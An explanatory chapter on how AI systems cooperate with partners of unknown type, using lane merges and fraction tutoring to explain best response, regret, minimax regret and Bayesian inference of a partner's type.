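# Cooperating with Partners of Unknown Type: Self-Driving Cars, Tutoring Systems and the Need to Adapt

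## What it means to cooperate with a partner of unknown type

An AI system often depends on someone it has never interacted with to complete its task. A self-driving car shares the road with unfamiliar drivers, and a tutoring program gets new students who may know a lot or almost nothing. The system has to decide how to act before it knows its partner's preferences, skill and habits, and then adapt as the partner's behavior reveals them.

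A self-driving car is in a lane that is about to end, and it signals to move into the next lane, where a driver it has never encountered is slightly behind. Some drivers will slow down and open a gap, while others will hold their speed or close up, and the car cannot tell from the other vehicle which kind of driver this is. If it moves in front of a driver who is not giving way, someone has to brake hard or the vehicles collide, but if it waits for a driver who would have let it in, it runs out of lane.

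A tutoring program asks a new student for 1/2 + 1/3, and she types 4/6. She may not know how to add fractions with different denominators, or she may have found the right denominator and made a mistake adding 3 and 2. She needs a full explanation in the first case, but it would waste her time in the second, and the program has only one answer to judge from.

### The basic terms

The driver and the student are both partners. A partner is the other agent, human or machine, whose actions affect how the AI's task turns out, whether or not it agreed to the role. A partner's type is the set of hidden features (preferences, skill, habits, knowledge) that determine how it acts in each situation. The relevant feature here is whether the driver gives way to a signalling car, or whether the student has learned to add fractions. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A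 driver's policy might include "ease off when a car ahead signals and there is room", and a tutor's might include "after a wrong answer, show a worked example".

The best response is the policy that does best with one particular partner. The car should signal and move over promptly if the other driver is the type who yields, and drop in behind him if he is not. Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019) define this formally in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, whose intended applications include driving and education. If the AI follows a policy π with a partner of type θ, its total expected reward is J_θ(π), in which later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The best response to θ is the π that makes J_θ(π) largest.

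In that formula, the type θ determines how the partner behaves and can also determine what counts as a good result, since a passenger who likes scenic routes and one in a hurry want different things from the same car. The definition assumes θ is known, but the AI does not know it. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a single fixed policy can then fall arbitrarily far short of the best response.

Adaptation means changing one's behaviour towards a partner during a task in response to what that partner has done. A merging car adapts if it drops back when it detects another driver closing the gap. If an engineer reads the logs a month later and rewrites the merging software, the software improves, but the change comes too late to help with that driver.

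A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. Driving on the left is the standard example. A smaller one is the flash of headlights from the driver behind during a merge. In some places the flash means "go ahead" and in others "keep out", and either meaning would work if everyone shared it.

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, and it readily produces conventions. Suppose engineers train a merging program in a simulator where every other car runs the same program. The copies may settle on a signal for "come in" that lets them merge flawlessly with one another but means nothing to a human driver. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce this problem to a game in which two players each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point only if they choose the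 same one. A pair that trained together can settle on a lever and score every time, but two strangers can only pick at random, so their expected score is 0.1.

### Where the problem came from

The early cases came from robot soccer. Research groups built whole teams of robots together, so every player had the same signals and plans. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) instead studied a single agent that joins an existing team it knows nothing about, where each member has its own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. They tested one adaptive and one predictive technique for fitting the newcomer in.

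Five years later, *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) posed the question as an open challenge to the AI community: build an agent that can work efficiently and robustly with teammates it has never met, on tasks to which they can all contribute. The term "ad hoc teamwork", meaning cooperation with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination, comes from this line of work. The paper opens with a human example, in which a cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country and several strangers run to help. Somebody has to call an ambulance and somebody has to check his breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language.

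Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to score candidates. An evaluator draws a task and a team that can do it acceptably, then replaces one member, chosen at random, with the candidate. The evaluator repeats this many times and adds up the teams' scores. Of two candidates, the one with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that range of tasks and that pool of partners. The score doesn't measure how well a candidate cooperates with strangers in general, so a car that scores well with one city's drivers may not do so with another's.

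Later research on zero-shot coordination started from the weakness of self-play. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) argues that self-play does no harm in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because any optimal strategy will do against an optimal opponent, but that in a fully cooperative task it leaves agents with arbitrary conventions that fail with anyone who was absent from training. Hu and colleagues ask what training method several firms should all use if they build agents separately, cannot agree on strategies beforehand, and know that the agents will meet. Their example is self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which encounter new traffic situations together every day.

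Researchers draw the boundary between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork differently. For Hu and colleagues, pure zero-shot coordination is distinct because the agent has no time to learn about its partner during the encounter, and the partner is itself designed for meeting strangers. Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, treat zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) describes the two as tightly connected. For cars and tutors, Hu and colleagues' second condition matters more than the label, because people do not satisfy it. The driver in the next lane never trained for encounters with unfamiliar robots, so a guarantee that holds between two zero-shot agents gives an engineer little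 assurance about how a car will coordinate with that driver.

### The usual assumptions, and where they fail

Mirsky and colleagues list three assumptions that characterise ad hoc teamwork. The first, no prior coordination, means that the AI cannot agree on roles or signals with its partners, or train alongside them, before the task begins. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, a chapter that compares several kinds of human teamwork, describes driving as coordination among strangers who will probably never meet and who must count on one another to follow official and informal rules. Because law and custom established those rules in advance, no public road strictly satisfies the assumption. But the rules don't determine whether a particular driver will let a merging car in. A tutoring system satisfies the assumption in its first lesson with a student but no longer does by the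 tenth, when it has a record of the student and she is used to the way it gives hints.

The second assumption is that the AI does not control its partner. It may influence what the partner does, but only through the policy the partner already has. This is a reasonable assumption on the road, where a car that edges towards the line may get a driver to slow down without changing his policy. It fits teaching less well, because a tutor's purpose is to change what the student knows, and her knowledge is part of her type. The assumption can still hold if the tutor works only through the student's own way of learning, which it cannot change, and Mirsky and colleagues' wording permits this reading. But the partner's type then changes during the task, and the AI causes the change.

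Stone and colleagues describe a small mathematical model by Stone and Kraus that captures part of this. A teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three arms, each of which pays out at random around its own average. Only the teacher knows the averages, and the learner can pull only the two worse arms. The learner tries any arm it has not yet seen and otherwise pulls the one that has paid best so far. Both players' winnings go into one total. Alone, the teacher would pull the best arm every time. With a learner watching, it can be worth pulling a worse arm to help the learner find out which of its two arms is better, even though the teacher knows how much this lowers the expected winnings for that round.

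A tutor that spends a minute on an explanation instead of moving on faces the same trade-off. The model is still far from realistic, since the teacher knows exactly how the learner learns and how many rounds remain. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2013) developed the idea further in *Teaching and leading an ad hoc teammate*, where an agent again knows more than its teammate and tries to steer it towards the best joint result.

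The third assumption is that the partner can contribute and is on the same side. Mirsky and colleagues allow teammates to have private objectives as long as these do not conflict with the common one. The merge does not meet this condition, because both parties want to avoid a crash but there is one gap and each would rather be in front. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) give a similar case in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in which a driver will make room for a car that is crossing several lanes, but only if that car commits to moving on and not staying in his lane. Bertino, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Artificial Intelligence & Cooperation* that cooperation does not require shared goals and can also arise between agents that each seek what is best for themselves. But results proved for agents with identical rewards do not necessarily carry over to such cases. In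 the classroom, the partner's ability to contribute is in doubt. A student is being tutored in fractions because she cannot yet add them, so she lacks the skill the task requires.

### Driver and student compared

Self-driving cars and tutoring systems face the same problem at very different speeds and with very different stakes. The table compares a typical case of each, a car merging into moving traffic and a program that gives practice exercises over a school term.

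| | Car merging in front of a stranger | Tutor with a new student |
|---|---|---|
| Time available to adapt | Seconds | Minutes in a lesson, months over a course |
| What the AI observes | The other car's position and speed, perhaps a signal or a flash of the lights | Answers, time taken, requests for hints |
| How far the goals agree | Both want no crash; each may want to go first | Largely; a student may care more about finishing than learning |
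| Cost of a wrong guess | A missed gap if too timid, hard braking or a collision if too bold | Needless practice, or a student who moves on without the skill; usually repairable |
| When the true outcome becomes known | Almost at once | Weeks later, in a test or when the next topic depends on the skill |
| Whether the partner is met again | Almost never | Yes, many times |

The car has little time to learn and its mistakes can be serious, but it does observe the outcome of its actions. This feedback is incomplete, because a car that holds back never observes whether the driver would have let it in. The tutor has plenty of time and can recover from most errors, but it may repeat the same one for weeks without any sign that it is an error. Ghosh and colleagues model this lack of feedback by letting the AI observe its rewards during development but only its partner's actions after deployment.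 This describes a tutor fairly well, since it can record every answer and still have no direct measure of whether the student learned.

### When the partner is another AI

A partner need not be human. The thesis *Making friends on the fly*, on robots that meet robots from other makers, predicts that common communication standards will lag behind the newest protocols, so machines will have to reason about unfamiliar teammates with limited information. Self-driving cars already meet unfamiliar machines on the road. World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") describes a video of three robotaxis from Waymo, Zoox and Tesla blocking one another on a narrow street in Austin. The Zoox reversed until a parked car stopped it, while the Waymo kept creeping towards the Zoox.

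Systems that can talk to each other can still cooperate poorly. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 language models on a six-by-six maze. Two agents each received a copy of the maze with about half the cells hidden, and they had the whole map only if they combined their copies. They had to agree on every move but could talk in any format. Nearly all the models did worse with an independent copy of themselves than they did alone, including many that solved the maze easily when one agent held both halves.

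In one failure, two copies of the same model used different conventions: one gave coordinates as row then column, the other as column then row. The mismatch was not obvious at first because the start and goal squares lay on the diagonal, where both orders give the same coordinates. The stronger models tended to state what their coordinates meant in the opening message. Newer models may do better than this 2025 set, but the result weakens the idea that sharing a design is enough to share a convention.

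### What adaptation requires

To adapt to a partner within a task, an AI has to infer the partner's type, act well in the meantime and notice change. These match three of the four subtasks in Mirsky and colleagues' survey, which are modelling teammates, selecting actions and adapting to new information. The fourth is choosing how to represent what the AI knows. Much of the existing work handles only some of the four, according to Mirsky and colleagues.

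The AI infers its partner's type from the partner's actions. If yielding drivers usually slow down when a car signals and other drivers seldom do, then a drop in speed is evidence that this driver yields. The AI usually keeps track with a belief, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to its partner's possible types and revises after each action. The student's 4/6 should raise the probability that she has not learned the skill, but not to certainty, because students who have learned it also slip.

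The AI has to act before it is sure of its partner's type, because the car cannot stop on the motorway to think and the student is waiting for a reply. Ghosh and colleagues use a loop in which the AI observes the situation, estimates the partner's type from everything the partner has done so far, takes the action that suits that estimate, and adds the partner's next action to the record. The policy receives only the single best estimate, so it acts the same way whether the AI is nearly certain of the type or almost undecided between two. When one of the possible mistakes is a collision, it makes sense to prefer an action that is acceptable under either type, such as holding the lane with the signal on for another moment. The tutor's equivalent is a short hint, which does little harm if the student merely slipped and helps somewhat if she did not know the method.

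The loop doesn't account for change, since in Ghosh and colleagues' model the partner's type is unknown but stays the same throughout deployment. Real partners can change. A driver who had started to make room may see a queue ahead and close the gap again, and if the tutoring works at all, the program's estimate of the student will become outdated. Evidence of a change also looks much like noise. Three right answers after a run of wrong ones may mean that the student has learned to add fractions, or that the last three questions were easy. An AI that weighs old evidence heavily will be slow to detect that she has learned, while one that discounts it quickly will revise its estimate after every lucky guess.

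## What an AI loses by treating every partner alike

In the lane merge, suppose the driver behind either makes room (type Y) or does not (type N), each with probability 0.5. The car can go, moving across in front of him, or wait. Going earns 10 points with Y and loses 90 with N, because then someone brakes hard or the cars touch. Waiting earns 0 with either type.

A car that knew the driver's type would go with Y and wait with N. It would earn 10 points half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 5. A car that cannot tell drivers apart has to treat them all alike. If it always waits it earns 0, and if it always goes it earns an average of -40. Its better choice is therefore to wait every time, which earns 5 points less per merge than it would average if it knew the driver's type.

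If p is the probability that the driver makes room, going earns 10p - 90(1 - p) on average, or 100p - 90, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.9. A car that is 85% sure the driver will make room should therefore still wait. If the car starts at p = 0.5, a hint such as the driver slowing down changes what it should do only if it raises p above 0.9.

The value of identifying a driver's type depends on the mix of drivers. If 90% make room, always going and always waiting both have an average payoff of 0, while a car that could identify each driver's type would average 9. If 99% make room, always going averages 9 and identifying the type averages 9.9, a gain of only 0.9.

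### Regret

Regret is the reward lost compared with the best response to the partner's true type. Waiting for a driver who would have made room has a regret of 10, and going in front of one who doesn't make room has a regret of 90.

When the car knows the mix of drivers, the policy with the highest average reward also has the lowest average regret. With a fifty-fifty mix, for example, a policy's average reward and average regret always sum to 5, so raising one lowers the other. *ROTATE*, a 2025 paper on training agents for ad hoc teamwork, shows that this equivalence holds for any fixed set of teammates that the agent meets with fixed probabilities.

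Engineers seldom know the mix of types, which may differ between cities and between rush hour and Sunday morning. One answer is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. If the car goes with probability q, whoever is behind it, its expected regret is 10(1 - q) with Y and 90q with N. Raising q lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at q = 0.1. The car then has an expected regret of 9 with either type.

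| Policy | Average reward with Y | Average reward with N | Average at fifty-fifty | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Always go | 10 | -90 | -40 | 90 |
| Go 10% of the time | 1 | -9 | -4 | 9 |
| Know the type | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

When 90% of drivers make room, any mixture of going and waiting earns 0 on average, while a car that knew each driver's type would average 9. Every fixed policy therefore has an average regret of 9 over the two types, so its regret must be at least 9 with one of them.

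Going 10% of the time improves the worst-case regret by only one point over always waiting, but it means the car cuts in front of an unyielding driver in one out of every ten such merges. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, compare minimax regret with maximising the worst-case reward, which in the merge means always waiting. They prefer worst-case reward where the result must never fall below some threshold, and give the example of minimising casualties in surgery. The weakness of worst-case reward is that a hopeless partner, with whom every policy does equally badly, can dominate the calculation. Such a partner doesn't affect minimax regret, because the regret with him is always zero.

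### The general result

*Towards Deployment of Robust Cooperative AI Agents* (Ghosh, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2020), the conference version of their 2019 paper, addresses the problem for tasks with many steps. It starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a task in which an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. It then adds the partner's type θ as a parameter. The reward R_θ(s, a) for taking action a in state s lies between 0 and a maximum r_max, and may depend on θ. The probability T_θ(s′ | s, a) of reaching the next state s′ also depends on θ, because the partner is acting too.

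This treats the partner as part of the environment. T_θ averages over the actions a partner of type θ might take, so the AI faces what looks like a one-agent task whose rules it does not fully know. Moving across leads to a clear lane with one driver and to hard braking with the other, as if the car were on two different roads.

The AI observes its rewards only during development, when it meets a limited number of types, so it can't find a good policy by trial and error with a new partner after deployment. But it still has the form of T_θ and R_θ from development, so it can estimate θ from the partner's actions.

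They define the best fixed policy as the π that minimises the largest value of J_θ(π*_θ) - J_θ(π) over all types θ. Here J_θ is the total expected reward with a partner of type θ, and π*_θ is the best response to that type. This extends the minimax regret of the merge to many steps. Their proposition is that for some tasks even the best fixed policy has arbitrarily large worst-case regret.

In the merge, the car can wait every time, so its regret never has to exceed 10, even if a crash were a thousand times worse. The loss can grow without limit only if every fixed policy does badly with some type of partner. Suppose two people meet on a narrow path and each must keep left or right. They earn K points if they match and nothing otherwise, and the stranger's type is the side he always keeps to. The best fixed policy is to toss a coin, which has a regret of K/2, and this grows without limit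 as K increases.

In any one task, the discount factor γ, which makes each later reward count for less, limits the total reward to r_max/(1 - γ), and regret cannot exceed that total. Regret therefore becomes "arbitrarily large" only as the stakes or the length of the task grow. The proposition is no reason to think that a particular car or tutor loses a lot, and its loss has to be calculated or measured for its own task.

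Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017) made an early measurement of this loss for driving in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*. Their simulated car had to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway, among drivers with hidden settings such as politeness, the weight a driver gives to how his lane changes affect other cars. One planner assumed that every driver had the same "normal" settings, and another knew each driver's true settings. The gap between the two planners measures the same thing as the 5 points in the merge, and Sunberg and colleagues found it significant. Planners that inferred the settings from the cars' motion nearly closed the gap, especially when the hidden settings were correlated with measurable ones.

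That is encouraging, but the conditions were favorable. The planners used the same driver model as the simulator and lacked only its settings. The simulation was also designed to prevent crashes, so the only possible harms from treating every driver alike were slower lane changes and more hard braking.

### The cost of a slightly wrong estimate

An AI that infers its partner's type will usually be a little off. Ghosh and colleagues prove a limit on what this costs. If the AI plays the best response to an estimated type that lies within a distance ε of the true one, its total reward falls short of the best possible by at most

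ε · α · r_max / (1 - γ) + I · √(2βε) · r_max / (1 - γ)²

The constant α measures how fast the rewards change with the partner's type. If a slightly different student wants nearly the same thing from a lesson, α is small. The constant β measures how fast behaviour changes with type, so when β is small, partners of similar type act similarly. The partner's influence, I, measures how much the partner's choice of action can change what happens next, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the partner has no influence, the part of the bound that contains I is zero, and the AI loses only because it may be pursuing slightly the wrong goal.

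The factor 1/(1 - γ) adds up the loss over the task. It is squared in the term containing I because a wrong prediction of the partner affects which states the AI reaches, and therefore all later rewards. Because of the square root, the AI has to cut its error to a quarter to halve that term.

The bound is very loose at ordinary parameter values. With γ = 0.9, r_max = 1, α = β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the reward part is 1 and the behaviour part is 44.7I, so the bound on the loss is 1 + 44.7I. But no policy can earn more than 1/(1 - 0.9) = 10 in this task, so the bound is uninformative once I exceeds about 0.2. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 with a partner of full influence (I = 1) would require an estimate within about 0.00005 of the true type.

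When the bound is loose, the theorem can't rule out a large loss, though the real loss may be small. The bound is least useful where the partner matters most, as in the merge, where the driver decides whether there is a gap at all. The merge also has only two types of driver, so the car's estimate is either right or completely wrong, and a theorem about small errors is of little use there.

### The gathering game

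Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea in a game on a 5x5 grid, where an AI and its partner collect two kinds of fruit that never run out. Each kind is worth between -1 and +1, and this pair of values is the partner's type. Only the partner knows the values. The AI loses 5 points if it lands on the partner's square and 2 if it stands next to the partner, so it has to help without getting in the way.

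They compared two adaptive methods. AdaptPool computes best responses to a range of types in advance, then at each step plays the stored policy whose type is nearest to the current estimate. AdaptDQN trains a single neural network that takes the estimated type as an input alongside the two positions, so it doesn't need to store a separate policy for every type. Both get their estimate from a program that infers from the partner's moves the fruit values that would explain them.

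The test covered 441 types, every combination of the two values in steps of 0.1. Both adaptive methods had clearly lower worst-case regret than the fixed policies, and AdaptPool did better with a finer spread of stored types. Ghosh and colleagues computed one fixed policy to minimise worst-case regret and another to do best on average. Under both, the AI avoided all the fruit and kept clear of the partner. This is safe when fruit is harmful but, like always waiting, it gives the partner no help when both kinds are valuable.

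The type estimate was sometimes poor even at the end, usually because partners with different fruit values behaved the same way. In these cases, the adaptive methods still did much better than the fixed ones. An AI can get a partner's values wrong and still predict his actions well enough to work with him.

It is doubtful how far this applies to driving. The partner in the game ignores the AI, because Ghosh and colleagues computed the partner's policy as if it were alone on the grid, but a driver may speed up or slow down in response to the car. The program also adapted too slowly for a merge, which takes seconds. It revised its estimate only at the end of each 500-step episode, and the experiment ran for up to 1,000 episodes. Even at ten steps a second, the first revision would come after 50 seconds, and the full run would take almost 14 hours. The experiment is better evidence for partners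 the AI meets repeatedly, such as regular users of a virtual assistant, the 2020 paper's intended application.

### Whether rules and caution are enough

A sceptic may argue that traffic works without people estimating each other's types. Drivers share rules, and a car that follows them and waits when in doubt will rarely hit anyone. On this view, adaptation takes a lot of effort and saves only a few seconds.

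In the merge, a car that always waits avoids every loss of 90 but gives up an average of 5 per merge. That may be worthwhile if the alternative is a car that guesses badly. But caution can also carry risks. Sunberg and colleagues cite an early study in which autonomous vehicles drove over 1.2 million miles without being legally responsible for any accident, yet had more accidents than the average conventional vehicle in the United States. They take this as a sign that the interaction with human drivers needed improvement. The evidence is old and doesn't establish that caution caused the collisions.

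Villin and colleagues trained policies for worst-case reward and for worst-case regret, with mixed results. One test was three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. The policy trained for worst-case reward mostly defected. It earned at least 3 points in every training pairing, whether with the nine fixed partners or with a copy of itself, but in the worst pairing it fell 9 points short of the best possible score. Two copies that always defect fall short by the same amount, since each earns 3 points over the three rounds and would earn 12 if both cooperated. The policy trained for worst-case regret was sure of only 2.26 points, but it never fell more than 3.79 short. Both policies could react to earlier rounds, so the difference came from their training objectives.

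In a cooking game, though, the cautious aim did better. It averaged 266.9 points over the training pairings, against 232.0 for the regret aim, and with partners from an outside benchmark even its worst-case regret was lower, at 118.0 against 187.1. Regret is harder to train on because it requires a best response to every partner, which Villin and colleagues could only estimate in the cooking game. How much an AI loses by being cautious therefore depends on the task.

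The argument from shared rules can be checked more directly. In *Who Needs to Know?*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2023) ask how much an agent must know about its partner to coordinate perfectly. They treat two partner policies as equivalent if exactly the same policies are best responses to both, since telling such partners apart would not change how the AI acts. In a small game, one can list every policy the partner might follow, compute the best responses to each, and group the policies whose best responses match. If there is only one group, the AI needs no prior knowledge of its partner. In their driving example, the AI needs to know which side of the road others use, but not their destinations or exactly how they accelerate.

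Lauffer and colleagues applied this to Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In one layout, the cooks walk around a central counter and must get an onion and a tomato into the same pot. The researchers found a single group in this layout, even though there seem to be many things to agree on, such as who fetches what and which way round to walk. Each cook can see the other and respond in time, whatever the other does, so one policy with the right reactions built in is best for every partner. Estimating the partner's type as well would gain nothing, though the AI still has to watch what its partner does.

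Another layout requires the onion to go in exactly one step after the tomato. It has two groups, depending on who brings which vegetable. When the pot blocks the cooks' view of each other, there are six groups, because the cooks must also agree in advance on which of three moments to use. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge matters in Overcooked only when both cooks must choose at the same moment between incompatible plans.

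The merge can be such a moment. The car's best response to Y is to go and its best response to N is to wait, so the two types fall into different groups. The car may have to commit before the driver has shown which type he is, and watching him doesn't always help in time. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) notes that the predicted paths of a conservative and an aggressive driver can look much the same just before the car reaches an intersection. Shared rules don't help either, because they let the driver decide whether to let the car in.

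Lauffer and colleagues' strict test treats two partners as different even if the AI would lose almost nothing by confusing them. They ran it on games of about ten steps with partners who play rationally. An engineer can use regret for a more practical test. The engineer lists the types the AI may meet, finds the best single policy, including any reactions to what the AI can see, and computes that policy's regret with each type. The engineer then compares the result with the delay, computing and wrong inferences that adaptation would involve. Adaptation is not worth having if one policy is close enough to the best response for every type on the list. The check does not cover kinds of driver that nobody thought to list.

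With the payoffs above, the merge fails this check, since the best single policy has an average regret of 5 at fifty-fifty and a worst-case regret of at least 9. A merge on a quiet road would probably pass, because if there is plenty of space behind the other driver, the car can merge behind him and lose almost nothing, whichever type he is. The right choice is less clear in a town where 99% of drivers make room. Knowing the type would add only 0.9 points to the average, but a car that always went would still lose 90 in one merge out of a hundred, and few engineers would accept that in exchange for a good average.

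A tutoring program can treat every student alike for some decisions but not for others. Every student needs to be shown where to type the answer, whatever she knows about fractions, but whether she should move on to the next topic depends almost entirely on what she knows.

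## Inferring a partner's type and acting before it is certain

Merging is worth the risk only if the probability that the driver behind will make room is above 90%, and the car's initial estimate is 50%. In the few seconds available, only that driver's behaviour can raise the estimate. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule on the merge

The rule needs a prior and a likelihood. The prior P(θ) is the probability the AI gives to type θ before it observes the partner. The likelihood P(a | θ) is the probability that a partner of type θ would take action a in the current situation. Once the AI has observed a, its belief in θ becomes

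P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every type θ′ the AI considers. The result is the prior for the next observation.

Suppose that just after the car signals, a driver who makes room (Y) eases off with probability 0.7. A driver who doesn't (N) still eases off with probability 0.2, for some other reason such as a bend ahead. If the driver eases off, the car's belief that the driver is Y rises from 0.5 to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.10), or about 0.78.

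| What the driver has done | Belief in Y | Average reward from going now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | -40 |
| Eased off | 0.78 | -12.2 |
| Eased off twice | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Eased off, then held his speed | 0.57 | -33.2 |

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. The car needs odds of 9 to 1 on Y. Each time the driver eases off, it multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, and each time he doesn't, it multiplies them by 0.3/0.8, or 0.375. Because one contrary observation lowers the odds so much, a driver who eased off once and then held his speed would have to ease off twice more before the car should go.

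Watching helps less than readers might expect from the table. A car that watches twice and goes only if the driver eases off both times earns an average of 0.65 points per merge, out of the 5 it would earn if it knew the driver's type. It misses the gap with about half of the Y drivers because they don't ease off both times, and it goes in front of the 4% of N drivers who ease off twice by chance.

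The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent given the partner's type. A driver who is slowing for a bend will still be slowing a tenth of a second later, so a car that counted ten speed readings a second as ten independent observations would assign a very high probability to one type because of a single event.

### A fixed list of types

The merge example uses the simplest representation of types, a fixed list. In *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015) treat each entry as a black-box program that takes the interaction history and returns a probability for every action the partner could take next. Experts can write the entries, or a program can extract them from records of past partners. The AI uses the list, a prior and the partner's actions to compute a probability for each entry. Since an entry may depend on the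 whole history, it can also describe a driver who keeps slowing once he has started.

Albrecht and colleagues prove that the AI's predictions eventually come as close as one likes to the true probabilities if the partner's type never changes, that type is on the AI's list, and the prior gives every type on the list a nonzero probability. The proof extends a theorem by the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer. *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (2015), an earlier account of the method, says the theorem implies that the agent's beliefs will become correct. This is slightly too strong, because the AI may never find out which type its partner is, even though its predictions become correct.

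Albrecht and colleagues give an example in which the partner plays C as long as the AI does. If the AI plays D, the partner switches permanently to D with a probability of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on its type. An AI that always plays C gets no evidence about the type. If it plays D once and the partner switches immediately, the AI's belief in the 0.5 type rises from one half to five sixths and stays there, because both types play D from then on.

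Confusing types that act alike is harmless as long as the AI keeps doing what it has been doing. The theorem covers only the future that follows from the AI's own choices, so it doesn't guarantee that a car that always holds back will learn which drivers would have let it in.

A type missing from the list is a more serious problem. Suppose the driver is neither Y nor N but is looking at his phone, and his speed wanders so that he eases off half the time whatever the car does. Each pair of observations, one in which he eases off and one in which he doesn't, multiplies the odds on Y by 3.5 × 0.375, or 1.31, so the odds tend to rise the longer the car watches. After twenty observations, ten of each kind, the belief in Y is 0.94 and the car moves across in front of a driver who has not seen it.

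The belief goes wrong because it measures only how well each type on the list explains the behaviour compared with the others. Albrecht and colleagues stress that this does not show whether a type is correct, and they propose a separate test. Their program simulates what a partner of the hypothesised type would have done at each step, scores the real and simulated actions on several measures of fit, and rejects the hypothesis if the real partner's score is too unusual. The AI can then try other types or fall back on a cautious default, which in the merge is to wait. The distracted driver would look suspicious on such a test, since a Y driver would ease off ten times or fewer in only about 5% of runs of twenty observations, but a merge rarely allows that many.

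### When a wrong list is good enough

A wrong list of possible types does not always lead to wrong actions. In another of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the AI's task is to choose the same side as the partner once. The AI's two hypotheses are that the partner always goes right and that it repeats the sequence left, right, right. Each predicts only about half of the partner's moves. But both correctly predict "right" on the second move, so the AI succeeds by then whatever it believes.

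If the AI's only hypothesis is that its partner alternates sides, starting with the right, the AI picks the wrong side every time while expecting to succeed. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of hypotheses critical if it can trap the AI in a cycle like this, where its actions look right under those hypotheses but a different action would finish the task.

They then compare two versions of the same AI, one that always knows the partner's type and one that relies on the list. If the situations the two versions pass through can be matched so that both move between matching situations with equal probability, both have the same chance of finishing the task within any given time. The hypotheses can therefore be false in detail, as long as they lead to equivalent behaviour. Engineers can check this with existing software for verifying such systems, but they need to know the true types, so they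 would run the check in advance against simulated partners.

These guarantees assume that the AI earns 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, so a bad move along the way has no penalty as long as the AI can still finish. This often fits a tutor that picks the wrong exercise, but it does not fit the car, which loses 90 for one wrong move.

The prior can also have a lasting effect. Albrecht and colleagues tested their method on 78 small two-player games with ten candidate types, always including the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds, yet different priors still led to different long-run payoffs, because the prior had influenced the AI's first moves and the partner had already reacted to them. This matters in a merge, where the first moves make up most of the interaction.

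### Preferences and capabilities

A list of two kinds of driver is crude, and a longer list soon becomes unwieldy. Inverse reinforcement learning instead describes the partner by what he wants, looking for a reward that would explain his behaviour. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The AI uses the partner's actions and a model of the choices open to him to estimate how much he values each outcome. It can then predict what he will do in situations it has never seen him in. Ghosh and colleagues' program made this kind of estimate when it worked out fruit values from a partner's moves.

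People do not always choose what they like best, so a common version of the method assumes that better actions are only more probable:

P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q_θ(s, a))

Here Q_θ(s, a) is how good action a is in situation s for someone with preferences θ, and β is how reliably he picks the better action. When there are two actions, the probability of choosing each depends only on β · d, where d is the difference between their values. A driver who eases off 70% of the time has β · d = 0.85, and one who does so 20% of the time has β · d = -1.39. We can infer only this product from the driver's choices in this situation, not β or d separately. A man who cares a lot about letting people in but pays little attention may therefore act exactly like an attentive man who cares a little, which is another case of different types acting alike.

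The method can also mistake inability for unwillingness. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, give the example of someone who leaves a bulky object for a household robot to carry. She may prefer to do something else or be unable to lift it. If she can't lift it, the robot should remember this for every later chore, but her preferences may apply only to the current one. Tisnikar and colleagues therefore describe the partner by a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether she can pick things up in the kitchen.

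After each task, their program draws 500 possible lists of capabilities. For each list, it plans how the whole team would have done the task, and it keeps the list if the plan is close enough to what happened. The proportion of kept lists that include a capability is the program's estimate of the probability that the partner has it. The program takes the team's goal and its members' preferences as given, whereas inverse reinforcement learning usually takes the partner's capabilities as given and infers goals or preferences.

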